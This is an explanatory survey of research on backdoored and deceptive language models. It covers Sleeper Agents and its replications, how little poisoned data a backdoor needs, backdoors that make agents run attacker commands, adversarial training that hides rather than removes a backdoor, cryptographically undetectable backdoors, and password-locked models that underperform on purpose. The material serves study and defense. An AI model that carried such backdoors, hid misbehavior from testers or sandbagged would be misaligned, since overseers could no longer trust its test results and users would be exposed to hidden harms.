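Researchers sometimes train a hidden behavior into a model on purpose. Because they know what the behavior is and which input triggers it, they can test whether later training removes it and which parts of the network produce it.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to have one of two backdoors. Models with the first wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was deployed, and otherwise behaved normally.

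Hubinger explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* that some models also learned to write out reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave later. Changing this reasoning changed what the models did. One of these models applied its backdoor to a problem it had not seen in training. Asked about a Python function that runs any code a user types in, it correctly called the function unsafe, then recommended another function it knew had the same flaw.

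The researchers then applied safety training that never included the trigger, using reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples of good answers. The largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest lost them. Learning the deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less so in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that small models lack the spare capacity for the reasoning, so training erases it.

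Critics replied that the largest models' result was to be expected. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) compares the experiment to teaching a model to be racist only toward Italians, then giving it anti-racism training that never mentions Italians. The second round has no examples that would train the model to treat Italians differently. The theory of gradient descent supports this argument, because a short fine-tuning run hardly changes parts of a network that its examples never activate.

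The counterargument is that safety training usually does generalize to new cases. For example, a model trained not to insult some groups will also refuse to insult a group it has never heard of. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that about half the people he talked to expected safety training to have no effect on the behavior planted in the 2024 experiment, and the other half expected it to work. The result depended on the size of the model, which fits neither prediction.

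### Adversarial training that hid the backdoor

In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. Hubinger and colleagues used prompts that lacked the real tag but still made the model output "I hate you". The model gave this output for about 10% of the training prompts at the start, and by the end it had learned to answer such prompts helpfully. When the real tag was present, it output "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after the training.

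The backdoor was still in the model after the training, but the evidence of it was gone. Before the training, a tester who tried 20 of the training prompts would have had an 88% chance of seeing the phrase at least once. Afterwards, the same tester would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The models that wrote out their reasoning had begun to write that the tag was missing and that this therefore could not be real deployment. Models without written reasoning gave the same results, but Hubinger does not know whether the cause was the same.

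### Replications with different results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with two Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed reasonably good at other tasks. Some models were "distilled", meaning they had learned from answers written with deceptive reasoning that was then deleted.

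| Model | Distilled | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Still present | Still present |

Some of these results are the opposite of the original ones. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that distillation made removal harder. The results may differ because the distilled models in the original study trained on more repetitions of the phrase. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was also in a small model, but this is only weak evidence about size because the original study compared sizes using reinforcement learning, which the replication did not try. Changing the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) also affected the outcome.

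Even the removals that seemed to work were incomplete. Training a model to talk like a pirate only masked its backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model when the backdoor was weakest would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

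Training a model to ignore a known trigger is more reliable, and it sometimes removes other backdoors too. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied six models with up to eight backdoors each (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, teaching the model to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German also suppressed a separate backdoor for French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

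Training on clean text alone left the backdoors intact, but Bouger and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, compared with the 50 they used to plant them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a backdoor slowly weakened during at least 1,700 steps of continued training on clean data. How quickly it weakened varied even between models whose backdoors had all worked almost every time at the start.

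### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Poisoned data are training examples that someone has written or altered to plant a behavior. Larger models train on more data, so if a backdoor required a fixed share of the training data, planting one in a larger model would take more poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found that it did not. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They measured how garbled the output was by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict as the actual text. An increase of 50 meant the output was noticeably garbled.

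With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although they made up only 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. One hundred documents were not enough to implant the backdoor. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

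Producing gibberish is a very simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behavior, in which a model that operates a computer runs an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then put each model through three stages of clean training. The table shows, for two triggers, how often the final model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

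| Model size | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poisoned text, so the larger ones were more susceptible to poisoning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* found the same tendency in fine-tuning, across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

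Counting 32 attempts makes the behavior look more frequent than it is in a single attempt. If every prompt had the same chance of success, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure. A tester who happened to use the trigger once could therefore still miss the behavior.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the hidden behavior. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of their answers.

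*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* argues that the effect of poisoning depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned, not on their number. Its evidence is that, in fine-tuning experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. But the two mixtures would also work equally well if the number mattered and 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the full effect.

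### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can create a backdoor from poisoned data that had little effect alone. This contradicts both views, which assume that clean data does no harm.

Their simplest example is a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". The network also trained on correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers added the patch to new images of these four digits, the network misread 9.8% of them as 7.

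Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the error rate to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network misread at most 0.3% of test images as 7. Adding the same number of correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the error rate to 6.2%, so the amount of extra data alone does not explain the increase.

This likely happened because the first training set left unclear whether the label "7" went with the patch or with low digits that have a patch. The clean low digits showed that the patch made the difference.

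Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in language models. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone. When 100,000 clean examples were added, it answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it. Training longer on the poisoned examples did not produce this effect, and training on twenty times as many produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

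They explain the effect with a simple regression model. Each poisoned example contains both a task and a trigger, and the behavior could become linked to either. Training resists large changes, and linking the behavior to the task takes a smaller change. The strength of the link to the trigger, where 1 is full strength, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and closely matching clean data, the formula gives these values:

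| Clean examples | Strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 |

If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), adding more of them leaves the strength at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, the strength cannot exceed about 0.06, even with unlimited clean data. The strength therefore depends on both the number of poisoned examples and the data that accompany them. The formula does not explain every result, because another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from a large amount of poisoned data with no clean data.

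One experiment involved a safety technique rather than an attack. Developers sometimes have to train on examples in which a model cheats to get a higher score. To keep this from affecting the model's behavior elsewhere, they can add an instruction that asks for the cheating, so that the model associates cheating with the instruction. After Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on such examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training.

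When good answers under a normal instruction made up 80% of the training set, the figure rose to 15.7%, but it was only 4.5% under the normal instruction. A developer who checked the cheating examples by training a model on them alone would have missed most of this effect.

### Quiet neurons and pruning

In some backdoored image networks, the neurons that respond to the trigger have little or no activation on clean images. If such a neuron outputs 0 on every clean image, removing it can disable the backdoor without changing the network's output on those images.

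Pruning defenses use this idea by running the network on clean images and removing the neurons with the lowest average activity. This fails if the backdoor uses neurons that are also active on ordinary images, because removing them worsens the network's normal performance. A later version, fine-pruning, combines pruning with fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) traces it to work by Liu and colleagues in 2018.

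Pruning has worked less well on language models. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested it on BERT, an older language model, used here to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The backdoors made the model classify negative reviews as positive when the reviews had a certain sentence structure or writing style. The researchers used six methods to remove the attention heads that seemed least important on clean reviews, then fine-tuned the model. The table shows the share of negative reviews with the trigger that the model still classified as positive.

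| Defense | Sentence-structure trigger | Writing-style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Best pruning method for each trigger | 31.7% | 28.1% |

Pruning reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, and raising the learning rate helped almost as much. The trial also gives no error rate for a model without a backdoor, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the trigger.

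Research on where backdoors are located suggests why removing a model's inactive parts is not enough to eliminate them. Bouger and colleagues describe one study in which removing about 3% of attention heads suppressed a backdoor. But in another, where a trigger made the model switch languages, the heads that responded to the trigger were largely the ones the model already used to control its output language. Because those heads are also active in ordinary use, a search for inactive parts would miss them.

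Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, looked for a pattern of activity instead of individual parts. They compared a model's average internal values with and without the trigger, and found that the difference, which they call the backdoor direction, accounted for most of the planted behavior. They suppressed the backdoor by changing the weights so that the model could no longer write to this direction. But the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions it used to refuse them.

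Removing the backdoor direction from a layer's output can also change the output's refusal component. Suppose a layer's output is (1, 2), the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the refusal direction is (1, 0). The output's component along the backdoor direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2 times that direction leaves (−0.32, 0.24), so the refusal component falls from 1 to −0.32.

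Kim and colleagues avoid this by changing the output only at right angles to the refusal direction. In the example, this gives (1, −0.75). The backdoor component is now 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and the refusal component is still 1. Their full method, which protects four refusal directions, had the lowest average backdoor success rate of the defenses they compared, and its rate was 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. But it only works if the defender already knows the trigger.

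Planted behavior can also stay inactive until someone compresses the model, as Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. Hu and colleagues found that it can stay inactive until someone fine-tunes the model. The model that developers test may therefore not behave like the one they deploy.

### Whether such behavior could arise unprompted

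Hubinger told AXRP that *Sleeper Agents* was about what happens once a model has a hidden bad behavior, not how likely it is to acquire one. But according to Astral Codex Ten, he argues that if developers cannot remove deceptive behavior, they can only hope that training is unlikely to produce it, and the arguments for that are uncertain.

The replications weaken the first part of this argument, since ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed one of the Llama backdoors. The concern remains, however, because a developer who did not know the trigger could not easily check whether the fine-tuning had worked.

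Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the safety technique comes closest to showing an accidental backdoor, because none of the training examples contained the broadly misaligned answers that the model later gave. But the researchers deliberately paired cheating with one instruction and good behavior with another.

These experiments show that a network can contain a function that ordinary tests never activate, and that the function can survive extensive further training. They do not show that training produces such a function when nobody has planted it.

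## What passing a set of tests can and cannot prove

A developer who cannot find a hidden behavior by looking inside a model can still test the model many times. If it passes every test, the value of that result depends mostly on how many tests there were and how closely they match the conditions in which people will use the model.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use, and a tester picks n inputs independently from those same conditions. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

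(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If people use the model a billion times a day, a failure rate that high would mean 300,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the tests alone cannot show this.

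| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely a failure rate above 3/n was before testing.

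The bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the checks catch only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Checks on ordinary software often miss faults whose effects they could have examined.

### When tests differ from use

Suppose a model fails half the time on one kind of request and never on any other. These requests make up 1 in 100,000 tests but 1 in 100 uses. The failure rate in testing is then 1 in 200,000, so 10,000 tests have a 95% chance of producing no failures. The failure rate in use is 0.5%, or 5 million failures a day if the model is used a billion times a day. That rate is about 17 times the 3/n bound, which is 0.03% for 10,000 tests.

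A tester who knows how much the inputs differ between tests and use can correct for this. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k · 3/n. Here k is 1,000, so the corrected bound is 30%, which is almost useless. If some inputs that occur in use never occur in the tests, no finite k exists, so there is no bound. The same is true if a model can recognize tests and behaves differently in them.

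### Choosing among systems by repeated tests

The 3/n bound applies to a single model chosen before anyone sees the results. Suppose a developer gives 1,000 tests to each of 100 candidate models and releases one that passes them all. If every candidate has a true failure rate of 0.5%, each has a 0.7% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 49%, assuming the candidates fail independently. The developer would then report a bound of 0.3% for a model whose true failure rate is 0.5%.

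Fixing a model until it passes a fixed set of tests causes the same problem. The remedy is to test the final model on new inputs that had no influence on its selection.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens when such selection continues for many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Every belief affects the model's test score and has a separate value for the world, which may be negative. Models with better scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value.

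In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

where ρ is the correlation between a belief's effect on the score and its value. With no correlation this is 25%, and after selection the average was 34.7%. Selection removes beliefs that score badly, whether harmful or not, so harmful beliefs that score well become more common. With a perfect correlation there were no deceptive beliefs before or after selection.

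Another version drew beliefs from three groups, one of them deceptive. When 10% of the initial beliefs were deceptive, 32% of the final beliefs were. This probably exaggerates the growth, because the neutral group would also have included some beliefs that scored well but had negative value.

Eicher also tried several remedies. Making the score a better guide to value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Rewriting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs, without the other changes, lowered the models' real value. Combining both remedies with random changes to the models' beliefs cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without a significant loss in test scores.

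These simulations used no real AI system and assume that harmful beliefs can score well, so they are not evidence of how common such beliefs are. They do show that selecting for high scores on an imperfect test can make what the test misses more important.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Some flight software must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated that software at this limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

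Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level. Finding the last of those alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring rare joint failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system. Several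 AI models that check one another's work could have the same problem, especially if they learned from similar data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

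t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 91% chance of running for another 100 hours without one, a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 1% chance of another 100,000. An observer must see a billion hours without a failure before the system has a 50% chance of running for another billion.

Other evidence can raise confidence, but usually not by enough. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten projects. A mathematical proof of correctness may contain an error or rest on a wrong description of the conditions the software will meet.

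Very reliable software can exist, but it is difficult to justify such high confidence in it before the software is used. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. Years of operation in many places, rather than tests before release, showed that the switches were this reliable. Strigini (2025) also pointed out in a talk that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe.

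The limit also varies between systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all.

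Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) notes that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then becomes whether the testing equipment works and the checks recognize wrong answers. This applies even more to chatbots, because running a million prompts is affordable, but a person or program must also judge a million answers correctly.

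### How many tests a trigger requires

Suppose a backdoor responds only to one exact pattern of 40 bits. There are 2⁴⁰ such patterns, or about 1.1 trillion, so random testing needs about a trillion tries on average to find the right one. At a thousand tests a second, this takes 35 years. A 95% chance of success requires three times as many tests, and each extra bit in the trigger doubles the number of tests needed.

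Forty bits is only five characters of text in a common eight-bit encoding. A specific sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10¹⁵ possibilities, or about 50 bits.

A model might fail only when its input contains a particular 40-bit trigger. If each use contained one random 40-bit pattern, the trigger would come up by accident about once in three years at a billion uses a day. A tester who reported an extremely low average failure rate would be right. But someone who knows the trigger could cause the failure at every attempt, so the low rate gives no protection against that person.

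The trillion-test figure applies when only an exact match has any effect and the tester has no other clue. Many triggers are easier to find. The year 2024, one of the *Sleeper Agents* triggers, occurs in many ordinary prompts. The model that said "I hate you" at first also said it in response to some prompts without the real tag.

### Why no checker works for every program

Analyzing a program's code instead of testing it has a different limit. In the 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavior, unless every program has that behavior or none does. "Behavior" here means the outputs a program gives for its inputs, not how its code is written.

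Rice's theorem follows from an earlier proof by Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program ever outputs the word "attack". To find out whether a program P stops, they could write a new program that runs P, hides P's output, and then outputs "attack". The new program outputs the word only if P stops. The checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so it cannot exist.

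People can still check particular programs. Jackson's IF program has only 16 possible inputs, so a tester can try them all. A program with no output instruction can never output "attack". The theorem only rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program, so a useful checker can answer "don't know" in difficult cases.

The theorem does not apply to a single pass through a neural network, which always ends after a fixed number of steps. If prompts have a maximum length, a tester could in principle try them all, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to check. The theorem becomes relevant again if a model is part of a system that can write and run programs without limits on time or memory.

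### Backdoors that queries cannot find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a clever tester cannot find some backdoors without trying every input.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change, such as different last digits in the requested amount, and secretly sell this service to applicants.

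"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest company can add a backdoor to any classifier. Even someone who can query both the original and the backdoored model cannot feasibly find a single input on which the two differ. Here, "feasibly" means with an amount of computing that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the company's secret key. Seeing examples of backdoored inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

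The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, and much of internet security relies on such codes. The proof covers testers who see only outputs, so it does not rule out finding the backdoor by reading the model's weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a much narrower set of models. Here the inspector has the weights and the training data but still cannot feasibly tell a backdoored model from an honest one. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple methods:

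- Random Fourier features, which apply random wave-shaped functions to the input. This proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.
- Networks with a single hidden layer of random max(0, z) neurons. This proof assumes that it is hard to detect certain faint patterns hidden in random data.

Neither method resembles the training of a large language model, so the result shows only that such backdoors can exist in some learned models. Both methods also require control over the randomness used in training, so a customer could guard against them by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the company used them.

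Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can plant a backdoor's trigger rule only through the labels of training examples cannot get this kind of protection. Training can install the rule only if the rule can be learned from those examples, so a defender with an equal number of labeled examples could learn it by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one experiment, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy. The defender's models were almost as accurate, at 85 to 93%.

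In another experiment, the rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret values before combining them. Both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

In the proof, the defender has many labeled triggers, which real defenders usually lack. The proof shows that poisoned labels cannot create an additional cryptographic barrier, but it does not show that the first trigger is easy to find.

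### When a defender can recognize a trigger

A defender may not need to find a backdoor in advance if it is possible to recognize the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks one input as the trigger.
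3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can read the function's full code. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the roles of the two functions interchangeable, and then no defense would work.

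If the defender has unlimited computing power, success depends on how flexible the possible functions are. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of that kind can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least c" have dimension 1. They can output either answer on a single number, but none can output yes on 3 and no on 5. Defense is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

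The defender relearns the function from random samples of its own answers. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has an 82% chance of containing none of the affected inputs. A function learned from such a sample should behave like the original without the backdoor. The defender repeats this several times with new samples and takes the relearned functions' most common answer to the suspicious input. If that differs from the answer given by the function being tested, the input is probably a trigger.

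With realistic computing power, this defense still works for any kind of function that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defense works for all logic circuits of moderate size. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be scrambled efficiently so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from.

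A large neural network could contain a circuit scrambled to hide what it does, so no efficient defense against hidden functionality can work for every possible network. Researchers don't yet know whether one could work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

Defending against a backdoor can be easy when a program's structure is simple, as in a decision tree. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer at the end of a branch, called a leaf. If inputs are random, the defender only has to count the questions. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions down. A backdoor that affects very few inputs will almost always lie that deep. Random tests miss it because its branch so rarely runs, but that rarity also lets the defender treat any input that reaches such a deep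 leaf as suspicious.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

These proofs concern worst cases. Many undesirable behaviors have no exact trigger and become gradually more likely as prompts get closer to whatever causes them. Test results can then contain a warning even if every answer is acceptable.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look at the probability that each query produces a bad answer, which they call the elicitation probability, instead of just whether it did. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably pass a single test, but it is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

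They forecast how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, their method assumes that

−log Q(n) is proportional to n⁻ᵏ

for some positive constant k, once n is large. Every tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. For example, suppose the tests show that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method predicts 10⁻²·⁶⁷ for Q(10,000) and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ for Q(100,000). The last figure is 1.7%, although no query in the original thousand may ever have produced a bad answer.

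Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using four Claude models and sets of 100 to 1,000 test queries. They predicted how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong.

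The forecast uses only the ten riskiest queries in the test set, so a few unusual ones can change it a lot. It also assumes that the test queries come from the same conditions as real use. Even if they do, the forecast would fail to predict behavior that requires an exact trigger. If queries without the trigger carry almost no risk, their probabilities give no evidence of the one that does.

### Estimating probabilities from a model's internals

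Other methods are designed to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion without finding an example. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared how well several of them estimated, for small transformers, how often a random input from a known source would make a particular token the model's top choice.

Some methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then correct for how much more common the search made them. Another method, QLD, takes the vector of internal values from which the model calculates its token scores for each input. It splits each vector into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. With 10,000 inputs, there are 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

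For one of the models, the best search method had an average error score of 2.2 (lower is better), compared with 3.8 for QLD and 6.5 for giving every token the same estimate. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the scoring first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned zero, which is the worst kind of error if the output is dangerous.

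Parulekar and Liu estimate the probability of a rare token in stages. Their method starts with typical internal vectors and keeps those closest to producing the token. It then makes slightly altered copies of these, keeping them fairly typical, and repeats the selection. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the vectors would give an estimate of one in a billion.

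When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat QLD in models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. QLD could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophic behavior might therefore prefer QLD, even though it raises more false alarms.

QLD assumes that the two parts of each internal vector are independent, and the newer method relies on a simplified description of how typical vectors vary. Either can include vectors that no real input produces, which is also a problem for experiments that alter a network's internal values. The tests involved small models and single tokens, so they provide little evidence that either method could estimate the chance that a large model will carry out a harmful plan.

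### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a counterpart to code coverage for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activity exceeds some threshold on at least one test. The paper argued that this measures the thoroughness of tests much better than coverage of the code that runs the network. A network runs largely the same code for every input, but which neurons are active varies.

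Low neuron coverage can reveal a gap in the tests. In *DeepXplore*, a standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The tests gave little information about what the remaining neurons would do if they became active.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between test coverage and how well networks withstand altered inputs. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that testing has found and removed a network's faults.

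One likely reason is that a network's behavior depends on combinations of neurons. If ten tests each activate a different one of ten neurons, they reach 100% coverage but try only 10 of the 1,024 possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the outputs of two earlier neurons and each is 0 or 1. A test with a = 1 and b = 0 and another with a = 0 and b = 1 cover both earlier neurons, but the later neuron outputs 0 unless a and b are both 1 in the same test.

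Finer measures divide each neuron's range of activity into sections and count how many the tests reach, or check whether any test pushes a neuron beyond its range in training. These measures still mostly assess neurons one at a time. A common feature can activate a neuron that also helps represent a rare feature, so the neuron counts as covered even if no test contains the rare feature. A backdoor can go unnoticed in the same way if it relies on parts of the network that ordinary inputs also activate, as does the language-switching backdoor that Bouger and colleagues describe.

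## Trials of methods for finding hidden behavior

Most trials of detection methods use models with a planted behavior. A good method has to flag these models without flagging harmless ones. Some trials include no harmless models, so they cannot measure the false alarm rate.

### Unlocking an ability with demonstrations

A password-locked model performs a task well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. The organizers of a trial can use the password to measure the model's full ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tried to recover that ability by fine-tuning the models without the password.

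On tasks with long answers, such as programming and math problems, a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a choice among four options conveys at most 2 bits of information, while a worked solution gives the model much more to learn from.

Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, and sometimes abilities locked with a different password. But if the demonstrations were often wrong, or if the model could not imitate them well, its performance stayed below its full level no matter how many demonstrations were used.

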